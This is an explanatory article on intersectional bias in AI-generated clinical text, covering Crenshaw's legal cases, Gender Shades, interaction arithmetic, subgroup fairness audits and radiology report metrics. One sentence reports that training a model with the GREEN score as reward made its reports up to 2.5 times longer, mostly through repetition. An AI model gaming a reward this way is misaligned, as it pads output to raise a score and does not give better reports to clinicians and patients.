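# Intersectional bias in generated clinical text

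## Generated clinical text and the meaning of compounded disadvantage

Intersectional bias in generated clinical text is a difference in the quality or content of machine-written medical text between groups of patients who share two or more characteristics, such as Black women or men aged 65 and over. The difference can disadvantage or favour a group. The text comes from language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large bodies of writing and, in radiology, also from images. An attribute is a recorded characteristic of a patient, such as race, sex or age band. An intersectional group is a set of patients who share a value on each of two or more attributes.

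Doctors already use these tools in ordinary practice. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of responding physicians used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, 28% to summarise charts, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% to draft replies to patients' messages. These figures are approximate because physicians reported their own use.

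### Kinds of generated clinical text

A radiology report usually consists of findings, which list what is visible, and an impression, which is a short conclusion. A model can write both from a chest X-ray. A sample report in *SDR* (2026), a paper on report-writing models, has the findings "Mild cardiomegaly. No edema. No consolidation or effusion. No pneumothorax" and the impression "Mild cardiomegaly", meaning a slightly enlarged heart. This impression is the diagnosis description, the part of a clinical text that states what the doctor or model found and what condition it suggests.

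Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 X-ray readings in which radiologists at a 12-hospital health system started from a model's draft. Documentation took about 160 seconds on average, compared with 189 without a draft, and colleagues who reviewed a sample of the finished reports found no difference in accuracy. However, the median chest report needed 31 word changes for every 100 words of draft, and the median report on other body parts needed 63. Because the draft can differ this much from the report that reaches the patient's chart, a gap between groups in one need not appear in the other, and an auditor has to decide which to score.

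Commercial versions are at an earlier stage. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had given its breakthrough designation to a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports. A second company, Harrison.ai, received the same designation in November. The designation does not permit sale. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes its software as investigational and reports that 16% of breakthrough devices reach marketing authorization. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company's model drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and the clinical history. This matters for an audit because the text, as well as the images, can convey a patient's identity to the model.

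A model can also generate only the impression, using findings that a radiologist wrote. In another sample from *SDR*, the findings include "Minimal peribronchial thickening is noted" (slightly thickened airway walls), and the impression reads "No pneumonia. Mild peribronchial thickening." Even this human-written impression changes "minimal" to "mild", and a scoring method has to rank differences about that small.

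Software often called an ambient scribe drafts visit notes from recorded conversations. A patient tells the doctor, "It gets tight here on the stairs, since about Sunday", and the software writes "Chest tightness on exertion for five days" (an invented example, as are the next two). *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises Lukac and colleagues' trial of two such scribes. Both somewhat improved measures of physician burnout, but both produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

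Medical teachers use language models to invent patient cases. A teacher might ask for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and get "A 34-year-old Black woman presents with a dry cough and enlarged lymph nodes on both sides of the chest." The model added the patient's age, race and sex, although the teacher had specified only the disease.

Advice is addressed to the patient, as in "Your potassium is a little high. Stop the salt substitute and repeat the blood test next week." Sometimes a clinician approves it first, and sometimes a chatbot gives it to the patient directly.

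Auditors can check only some kinds of generated clinical text against a source. They can usually compare an X-ray report with the radiologist's own report, and they can compare a visit note with the recording of the visit, but an invented patient has no chart to compare with.

### Three things people call bias

In everyday use, "the model is biased" can mean that its text is less accurate for some patients, that it portrays them differently, or that its recommendations change depending on who the patient is. Each meaning needs a different test, and a model can pass one and fail another.

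Fairness researchers call lower accuracy a quality-of-service harm. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with speech recognition, comparing word error rates across groups defined by race and gender. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. The example also applies to ambient scribes, since a scribe that mistranscribes a patient's speech bases its note on the wrong words. In an X-ray report, the equivalent error is a missed or invented fracture, which the auditor finds by scoring the generated text against the reference text.

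Portrayal is a separate matter, because two accurate notes can give different impressions of a patient. "Reports pain of 8 out of 10" and "claims pain of 8 out of 10" record the same number, but "claims" can lead the next doctor to doubt it. In invented cases, if nearly every sarcoidosis patient is a Black woman, students may learn to look for the disease in one group and overlook it elsewhere. This is usually called representational harm. It can be established only by counting across many texts, because a single case of a Black woman with sarcoidosis is reasonable.

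A recommendation that changes with identity can become what Herlihy and colleagues call an allocative harm, an inequitable distribution of information, opportunity or resources. Their running example is a hypothetical hospital that uses a model's readmission risk score to pick patients for extra care after discharge. They measure the share of a group that the hospital picks, and the share it fails to pick among the group's patients who returned within 30 days. The distinction also applies to text. If a model advises a scan for fewer women than men, that might be correct because fewer of the women need one. The greater concern is how many women who needed a scan were advised to rest. The common method here is an identity-swap test, which gives the model the same case several times and changes only the patient's stated or implied identity. A changed answer is evidence that identity affects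 the output, but not necessarily that the output is wrong, since some changes are medically appropriate. For example, abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman should prompt a pregnancy test.

### Crenshaw's argument

The idea that two attributes need examining together comes from American employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) introduced the term intersectionality while analyzing how courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women.

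Her first case is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women. They could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court answered the sex discrimination claim by pointing out that General Motors had hired women before 1964, but those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination case against the company, which they said would defeat the purpose of their suit.

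The plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* lost for a different reason. The court held that a Black woman could not represent all women, so she had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone. Those numbers were so small that, by the court's calculation, promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have brought the group to its expected share. The same difficulty arises in audits of small intersectional groups.

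Crenshaw describes four ways Black women can experience discrimination. Sometimes they experience it much as white women do, and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they experience double discrimination, the combined effects of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. And sometimes they experience discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Elsewhere in the article she is less careful and calls the intersectional experience "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". The four-part description is a better guide for measurement because it leaves open whether the effects are additive. Her argument concerns law and subordination, and arithmetic on quality scores cannot capture all of it.

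### Gender Shades

The best-known early application in machine learning had nothing to do with medicine. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. Overall accuracy ran from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rates for the four groups looked like this:

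| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and at least 61% of each program's errors. Photo quality was one possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately, where image quality was comparable across skin types, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

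These rates are out of date. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the vendors updated their systems after publication and substantially reduced the gaps. A later retest, *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), also found much higher accuracy on darker-skinned women in programs from Amazon and Microsoft, but it raised the possibility that the companies had by then used the test portraits for training, which could make the improvement look larger than it was. An open-source classifier in the same retest still had a gap similar to the 2018 ones.

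### Compounded gap and interaction

Suppose an auditor scores generated reports from 0 to 1 and averages the scores for four groups of patients. The average is 0.80 for white men, 0.76 for white women, and 0.75 for Black men. (The numbers are invented, and the order of the groups is not a prediction.) White women's reports average 0.04 lower than white men's, and Black men's average 0.05 lower. If these two differences add, reports for the fourth group, Black women, should average 0.80 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.71.

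The interaction is the amount by which the real score departs from that prediction. Write Q for average quality, with a first subscript of 1 for women and a second subscript of 1 for Black patients:

interaction = (Q11 − Q01) − (Q10 − Q00)

If Black women score 0.65, the interaction is (0.65 − 0.75) − (0.76 − 0.80) = −0.06, which is worse than additive. The first bracket is the difference between women and men among Black patients, and the second is that difference among white patients. If Black women score 0.74 instead, the interaction is +0.03, which is better than additive. Swapping the roles of race and sex gives the same answer. The linear model that Herlihy and colleagues fit to group performance includes terms for combinations of attributes. With two attributes coded 0 and 1, the combination term equals this interaction.

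A compounded gap, which is a different and weaker condition, is a gap for an intersectional group that is larger than the gap on either attribute alone. The table shows four possible scores for Black women. Its last two columns give the gaps that a single-attribute audit would report if the four groups were equally large.

| Score for Black women | Gap to white men | Interaction | Gap between men and women | Gap between white and Black patients |
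|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.74 | 0.06 | +0.03 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 0.78 | 0.02 | +0.07 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

In every row, the gap between white men and Black women is the sum of the two single-attribute gaps, which is always true when the groups are of equal size, whatever the interaction. So whenever men score above women overall and white patients score above Black patients overall, this gap must be larger than either single-attribute gap, even without an interaction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "compounded biases" to mean this larger gap, so the term is not evidence of an interaction. An additive gap can still be harmful, because a patient who gets a report of quality 0.71 is just as badly served whether or not race and gender interact.

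In the last row, Black women score 0.78, above both white women and Black men, yet their gap to white men still counts as compounded. The effect of gender reverses between the two racial groups, since being a woman goes with a loss of 0.04 among white patients and a gain of 0.03 among Black patients. Reporting only that the gap is compounded would hide this reversal, which is a good reason to publish all four averages.

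The *Gender Shades* figures contain large interactions. If the separate effects of skin type and gender simply added together, the error rates for darker-skinned women would be 7.7% for Microsoft, 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM. The actual rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. For Face++, skin type made almost no difference among men (0.7% against 0.8%, or about two misclassified faces against three) but a difference of 28.5 percentage points among women.

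However, the sign of an interaction can depend on whether effects are assumed to add or multiply. IBM's program erred 40 times as often on darker men as on lighter men, and about 24 times as often on lighter women. If these effects multiply, the predicted error rate for darker women is 284%, which is impossible, and the actual rate of 34.7% is far better than expected. The prediction is so high because the baseline is tiny. IBM's 0.3% error rate for lighter men represents roughly one misclassified face. For quality scores like those in the invented example, the choice of scale hardly matters, since multiplying predicts 0.7125 and adding predicts 0.71. It matters a great deal for rare errors, such as a missed pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), so an auditor should choose the scale before looking at the results.

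## What a single-attribute audit can miss

A single-attribute audit compares women with men and, separately, Black patients with white patients. Both comparisons can show little difference even when one intersectional group gets much worse text than the others. This happens when gaps in opposite directions cancel out, or when the badly served group is too small to move the averages much.

### Gaps that cancel out

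*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates cancellation with an imaginary population. Half the people are blue and half are green, with equal numbers of men and women in each colour. A classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories, accepts only blue men and green women. It therefore accepts half of each sex and half of each colour. An auditor who checks colour and sex separately finds no difference in acceptance rates, although the classifier rejects every blue woman and every green man.

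*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases where a classifier looks fair on each attribute but treats people with some combination of them badly. The name is an analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Subgroup fairness is the stricter requirement that groups defined by combinations of attributes also get similar treatment.

For generated text, replace acceptance with a correct statement of the main finding. Suppose a model drafts X-ray reports for four groups of equal size, with these (invented) shares of correct reports:

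| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Black patients | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Every single-attribute average is 85%, yet white women and Black men get a wrong main finding twice as often as the other two groups. The interaction is (90 − 80) − (80 − 90) = +20 points. Black women are among the best-served patients here, so an auditor who checked only that combination of race and sex would still miss the problem. This example is invented, but the pattern also appears in results for UniRG-CXR, a model that writes chest X-ray reports.

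### Gaps that shrink in the average

Suppose the model drafts reports for 400 white men, 400 white women, 150 Black men and 50 Black women. It states the main finding correctly in 90% of reports for each group except Black women, for whom it does so in 70%. Among women, 395 of 450 reports are correct, or 87.8%, against 90% for men. Among Black patients, 170 of 200 are correct, or 85%, against 90% for white patients. A single-attribute audit would therefore report gaps of 2.2 points by sex and 5 points by race, although accuracy for Black women is 20 points lower than for every other group.

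When all the other groups score alike, as they do here, the gap a single-attribute audit finds is the real gap multiplied by the affected group's share of the larger group. Black women are one in nine of the women and one in four of the Black patients, so their 20-point gap appears as 2.2 points in a comparison by sex and 5 points in a comparison by race. A third attribute can shrink the visible gap further. If the problem affected only the 10 Black women over 65, the gap between women and men would be 0.4 points, which most auditors would ignore.

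### Auditing every group

One remedy is to check every group that the attributes can define, but each new attribute multiplies the number of groups. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, and a computer can quickly average the scores for all of them. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 groups, and 18 make 262,144. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, say that real applications typically involve 10 to 20 attributes on which discrimination is illegal.

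In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group without listing every group is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance even if no rule predicts well. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people but accepts women over 65 less often. Then the rule "it rejects women over 65 and accepts everyone else" predicts its decisions slightly better than a coin toss. Conversely, any rule about attributes that beats a coin toss identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can always find such a rule in a reasonable time, even if the groups are simple combinations such as "Black, female and over 65".

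This worst-case result rarely matters for an audit of two or three attributes, where the usual obstacle is too few patients per group. It matters more when there are a dozen attributes, or when groups can be defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes passes a threshold.

Heuristic searches, which come with no guarantee, can still find many badly treated groups. In their *Empirical Study*, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search four data sets on violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, student grades and incomes. They trained some classifiers to equalise false positive rates on each attribute separately, and others to equalise them across subgroups. On three of the data sets, the first kind had much larger subgroup gaps than the second. On the bar exam data, equalising rates on each attribute nearly equalised them across subgroups too. Having few attributes does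 not explain this exception, because the income data had three attributes, one fewer than the bar exam data, and still showed a large difference.

Before any correction, the largest gap in the crime data was equivalent to a 26-point difference in false positive rate for a group making up a tenth of the population. However, the researchers trained and tested on the same data, so these results might not hold for new cases. A heuristic search that finds no large gap is also weak evidence that none exists, since it may have missed the worst group. To check for this, the researchers exhaustively searched 400 groups based on two attributes in the crime data, and found that no large gap remained after training for subgroup fairness.

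A separate difficulty is how much a small group should count. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's distance from the overall rate by its share of the population:

size-weighted gap = share of population × |group's rate − overall rate|

In the balanced example above, each group is a quarter of the patients and 5 points from the average, so the measure is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The 50 Black women are 5% of the patients and 19 points below the overall 89%, so for them it is 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would fail the first model and pass the second. Molina and Loiseau object that, because of this weighting, the measure does not protect minorities. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting as statistically necessary, because nobody can reliably estimate the rate for a tiny group.

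*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) offers an alternative called differential fairness, which uses ratios between groups and ignores their size. Black women in the example get a wrong main finding three times as often as other patients, and that ratio would be 3 whether there were 50 of them or 5,000, though it would be much less certain with 50. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats the small size of intersectional groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. That seems right, because choosing a tolerance that discounts small groups means deciding whose bad reports matter. In a medical audit, it is safer to publish both the unweighted gap and the number of patients.

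### What single-attribute figures do establish

A single-attribute gap means that some pair of intersectional groups differs by at least as much. If women's reports average 5 points below men's, then some group of women scores at or below the women's average and some group of men scores at or above the men's, so those two groups differ by at least 5 points. This holds however the auditor subdivides the patients, even by attributes the hospital never recorded.

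The largest gap between intersectional subgroups is at least as large as the single-attribute gap, and it can be larger. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), a paper on training fairer models, reports gaps for each attribute separately and warns that equalising results on every attribute does not limit the gap between subgroups. It therefore describes its results as marginal fairness, the term for fairness on one attribute at a time. Single-attribute audits could usefully adopt that label.

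An auditor who knows the size of each group as well as the single-attribute averages can narrow down the four separate scores a little, though less for smaller groups. In the 1,000 reports above, Black patients had 170 correct reports. At most 150 of these were for the 150 Black men, so at least 20 of the 50 Black women had a correct report. The averages therefore fit any score for Black women from 40% to 100%, compared with 70% to 100% in the balanced example.

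To find better limits, Molina and Loiseau measure unfairness by the ratio between two groups' chances of getting the same result. They proved that the single-attribute ratios multiply if the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who get the same result. Under those conditions, if a model advises a scan 1.2 times as often for men as for women, and 1.25 times as often for white patients as for Black patients, the largest ratio between intersectional groups is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The blue and green population fails the second condition because every blue person the classifier accepts is a man, even though colour and sex are unrelated in the population.

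Molina and Loiseau consider these conditions too strong to expect in practice, so they also proved a general bound, which adds a margin for how strongly the attributes depend on each other. They tested it on classifiers that predicted poverty from 1990 US census records, using 12 sets of eight attributes. The resulting bounds were loose, and Molina and Loiseau call them "not very effective". Combining the single-attribute ratios as if the attributes were independent gave an estimate reasonably close to the true figure on average. But on artificial data with ten attributes, this estimate was near zero regardless of the true unfairness.

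Their compromise is more useful to an auditor. It crosses only some attributes, starting with those whose dependence causes the most error, and stops when the merged groups have too little data. This improved the estimates. Someone auditing X-ray reports could similarly cross race with sex and leave insurance type separate. The method applies to categorical results, such as whether a report mentions a pneumothorax, and would need adapting for an average quality score.

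Some clinical evidence also shows how much correcting for one attribute at a time can achieve. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) corrected models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. In data from a Boston hospital for adults, the average false negative rate across intersectional groups was 14.2%. Correcting for race and gender separately reduced it to 13.2%, and correcting for combinations of the two reduced it to 12.5%, so the separate corrections achieved somewhat more than half of the improvement. For calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and actual risk, they achieved half of the improvement at that hospital and about four-fifths at a children's hospital. These models produce risk scores, so the proportions may be different for generated text.

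### Why audits rarely cross attributes

Auditors have good reasons to begin with single attributes. The groups are larger, so their averages are steadier. The example above has 450 women but only 50 Black women. The results are also simpler to report. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands give 11 averages when taken separately and 40 when crossed, and 40 averages allow 780 pairwise comparisons.

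Much fairness software is designed for only a few groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) explains that developers can't just enter each intersection as a new attribute, because the number of groups grows exponentially as attributes are combined, and each group has few records. Missing data can also prevent intersectional analysis. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* crossed sex with both race and age in two public collections of chest X-rays, but only with age in two others. In a fifth collection, more than 83% of the test records lacked sex, age or both, so the researchers did no subgroup analysis.

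These are strong arguments against crossing everything. They are much weaker against crossing race with sex in a set of several thousand reports.

An audit that includes a crossed table should still report the single-attribute figures. If an auditor leaves out every group with fewer than 30 patients, those patients disappear from the table but still count in the averages for women or for Black patients. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example in which a model is fair to subgroups by the size-weighted measure but still has a gap of 0.4 on one attribute. The paper recommends monitoring both subgroup and single-attribute fairness.

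Few researchers report results for combinations of patient attributes. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, found intersectional analyses in 22% of 87 publications. The share could be higher among studies that tested a model, because some of the 87 were reviews or methods papers, which may have had no patients to group this way. But Alluhaibi had already excluded 92 reports that gave no results by patient characteristics, and counting them would lower the share to about 11%.

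Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*. They describe intersectional effects as "infrequently considered" but do not give a count. Race or ethnicity appeared in 56% of the papers, gender or sex in 52% and age in 30%. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, reports finding no earlier research on language models that systematically explored sex and race together in clinical bias.

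Many developers do not run even a single-attribute audit. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, only 8 of 121 studies in that field reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias, and 105 did not mention equity.

### The objection from intersectional theory

Some scholars object that even a complete table of crossed groups does not capture the systems that disadvantage people. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) starts from the theory that overlapping systems of oppression harm people, and infers that AI developers should enforce fairness at the intersections of protected attributes. The scholars dispute this kind of inference, which replaces racism and sexism, things that people and institutions do, with columns for race and sex in a data set.

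*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian et al., 2023) reviewed 30 AI papers that cited intersectional scholarship and found that they overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to fairness metrics over subgroups. Most said little about social context, and when they mentioned power, it was usually power within the process of building AI.

If Black women get worse X-ray reports because the hospitals that treat many of them have older machines, an audit that compares scores by race and sex would show the gap but not its cause. A developer could close the gap by making the other groups' reports worse, a danger that Lett and colleagues note for methods that equalise error rates. The audit would also leave out women who needed an X-ray and never got one.

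The philosopher Youjin Kong, in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), criticises the view that fairness means similar outcomes across all subgroups. In a summary on the Blog of the APA, *Unfairness in AI* (2022), Kong explains that an auditor who takes this view seriously must keep dividing Black women by class, sexuality, disability and so on until each group is one person. An auditor who stops earlier risks fairness gerrymandering among the groups left undivided.

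Lett and colleagues partly answer the general objection by treating race, ethnicity and gender as "imperfect proxies" for systemic racism, systemic sexism and barriers to care. On this view, a low score for Black women is a reason to investigate how they were treated, but the table does not explain the score. Ovalle and colleagues leave room for this approach, since they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". Crenshaw's own argument against General Motors also relied on a count by both race and gender, the number of Black women the company had hired. The objection is a good reason to look beyond the table, but it does not show that an auditor can do without one.

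Kong's dilemma is harder to escape. Kearns and colleagues point out that dividing people into ever smaller groups makes fairness useless as a concept, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong. They therefore audit only groups that a simple rule can define. This restriction is mathematically convenient, but that is no reason to think these groups are the ones that suffer. An auditor has to choose the groups in advance from what is known about who gets worse care. A hospital that treats many recent immigrants, for example, may have more reason to combine sex with language than with age.

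## Choosing a measure of quality for a diagnosis description

The score an auditor uses to compare groups can determine the result. In Chen and colleagues' study, a score based on shared words and a score based on clinical findings ranked age and racial groups in opposite orders. *CTest-Metric* (2026), a framework for testing scores for CT reports, sensibly proposes that a score should be insensitive to writing style and sensitive to subtle but critical factual errors, a standard many common scores don't meet.

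### Shared words and shared findings

Suppose a radiologist's impression, which serves as the reference text, reads: "There is cardiomegaly with mild pulmonary oedema. No pleural effusion, pneumothorax or focal consolidation." (Oedema here is fluid in the lungs, an effusion is fluid around them, and a consolidation is a solid-looking patch.) Two models write drafts (all three texts are invented):

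- Draft A: "There is mild pulmonary oedema. No pleural effusion, pneumothorax or focal consolidation."
- Draft B: "The heart is enlarged and the lungs show slight oedema. No consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax."

Draft A copies most of the wording but omits the enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), while Draft B reports both abnormalities in different words. Chen and colleagues describe a real case like Draft A. A model summarised similar findings for a woman and a man who both had cardiomegaly and oedema. It named both conditions in the woman's impression but left cardiomegaly out of the man's.

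ROUGE measures how many words, or runs of words, two texts share. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. The reference has 14 words and Draft A has 12, all of which also occur in the reference:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the draft = 12 ÷ 12 = 1

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference = 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.92

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. For Draft A that is also 12 words, so the score is again 0.92. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the draft's word runs that occur in the reference, separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. For Draft A the shares are 12/12, 10/11, 8/10 and 7/9. BLEU multiplies their geometric mean, 0.87, by a penalty of 0.85 for being shorter than the reference, which gives 0.73.

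The CheXpert score compares findings rather than wording. A program called a labeller reads each text and fills in 14 labels: 12 for kinds of abnormality, one for support devices such as tubes, and one for "no finding". *CheXpert Plus* (2024), which describes a public collection of X-rays and reports, gives four possible values for each label: positive, uncertain, negative or not mentioned. The reference has two positive abnormalities, and Draft A has one of these and no others, so Draft A's precision is 1/1 and its recall is 1/2.

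| Measure | Draft A (omits cardiomegaly) | Draft B (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0 |
| Recall of positive findings | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 of positive findings | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The omission barely lowers Draft A's word overlap but halves its finding recall. An auditor who used only ROUGE or BLEU would prefer Draft A to Draft B, even though Draft B includes every finding.

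Even a findings score can hide the omission if it counts every label. Draft A matches the reference on 13 of the 14 labels, or 93%, because most of them are negative or unmentioned in both texts. An audit should therefore state which labels it counts and report precision and recall separately, since precision drops when a model adds false findings and recall drops when it misses real ones. The labels also record oedema and fractures without the severity of the oedema or the side of the fracture.

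### Entities, composites and model judges

RadGraph-F1 captures more detail. A program marks the entities in a report (body parts and observations) and the relations between them, such as "mild" describing "oedema", and the score is an F1 over both. By a hand count, the reference has nine entities and Draft A shares eight of them, which gives an entity F1 of 0.94, and no relation is missing. The score barely changes because the enlarged heart counts for no more than the word "focal". In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) criticise word-overlap and concept-matching scores in general for weighing every discrepancy equally.

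RadCliQ combines several other scores, including BLEU and RadGraph-F1, in a formula fitted to predict how many errors radiologists would count. A lower value is better, although the public leaderboard ReXrank shows the reciprocal, so higher is better there. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their model UniRG-CXR to maximise a combination of scores chosen to match RadCliQ. Its high RadCliQ results therefore partly measure how well it learned its target. The researchers also had four radiologists rate its reports from 1 to 5, which is a more independent check, though the radiologists' agreement with each other was only 0.54.

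GREEN gives the comparison to a language model, an arrangement known as a model judge. The model matches findings between the two texts and counts clinically significant errors in six categories:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

Draft A has one matched abnormality and one significant omission, so it scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the judge also counts the three correctly excluded conditions as matches, the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. An auditor should therefore read some of the judge's output before relying on the score. Two newer scores also use a model judge. CRIMSON adds the patient's context and weights errors by clinical significance, and RadFact splits both reports into single statements and checks whether the other report supports each one.

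These scores can also have problems. Corbière and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which using GREEN as a training reward made reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

### How well the scores agree with radiologists

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, compared scores for report quality using ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-rays with four candidate reports each, in which six radiologists had counted the errors. For each pair of reports on the same X-ray, they checked whether a score rated the report with fewer errors as better, which would happen half the time by chance.

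| Measure | Agreement on all errors | Agreement on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 76.9% | 68.7% |
| GREEN | 73.9% | 68.5% |
| RadFact | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| CheXpert-style labels (F1) | 59.3% | 63.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| BLEU | 45.1% | 49.1% |

Here "all errors" means both invented and omitted findings. Word overlap and RadGraph-F1 did no better than chance on omissions, as we would expect from the worked example.

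However, the candidate reports in ReXVal are real reports about other patients, not model-written ones. The set's makers picked them because they scored highly on an automatic measure, and this selection could make some measures look worse than they are. Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists annotate 100 model-written reports, and the ranking of measures largely disappeared. For omissions, BLEU agreed with the first radiologist 63.4% of the time and GREEN 61.0%, but both agreed with the second about 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. For invented findings, only CRIMSON was clearly useful, agreeing with each radiologist about 76% of the time.

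RadMatch, a score developed by Corbière and colleagues, extracts the findings from each report, matches them and grades every difference. They measured its agreement with radiologists using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. On ReXVal, RadMatch reached 0.79, compared with 0.63 for GREEN and 0.65 for CRIMSON. Agreement between radiologists was 0.81. On a harder set of model-written reports, RadMatch fell to 0.52, more than twice the result for the best earlier metric.

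When radiologists counted errors in reports on CT scans, they agreed fairly well on the total (0.69) but much less on the number of significant errors (0.40). If an audit counts only significant errors, its result depends heavily on who decided what was significant, so it should report the total as well.

Descriptions are harder to score than lists of findings. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments of whether paired reports were inconsistent with the consensus of four senior radiologists, using just over 90 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for judgments about findings, 0.62 for diagnoses and 0.55 for descriptions.

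### Text without a reference

Advice to patients and invented cases usually have no reference text, so auditors measure properties of the text itself. The most common is readability. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A message of 100 words and 150 syllables in ten sentences has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6, the level that US health bodies recommend for patients. If the model formats the same words as two bulleted lists without full stops, a program may count only two sentences and calculate a grade of 21.6, even though many readers would find the lists easier to read.

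In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) generated 42,000 pieces of medical advice for patient profiles that varied by age, sex and ethnicity. The average reading grade level was 22.5 for men, 22.7 for women and 24.6 for intersex patients. Grade 22 would mean about ten years of study after secondary school, which is implausible for chatbot advice and suggests that formatting affected the figures. The two-grade gap could still reflect harder language, but someone would have to read the messages to find out. They also report that the largest gaps were about twice as large when they crossed sex with ethnicity. Part of that increase is expected, because crossing turns seven groups into 21, and the highest and lowest of 21 averages usually lie further apart.

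A difference in reading level can also be appropriate. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 wrote at about a grade 7 level for patients with a high school education or less and grade 12 for patients with a medical degree. They also caution that readability is not the same as comprehension. Nor does readability measure accuracy, since a dangerously wrong instruction can be easy to read.

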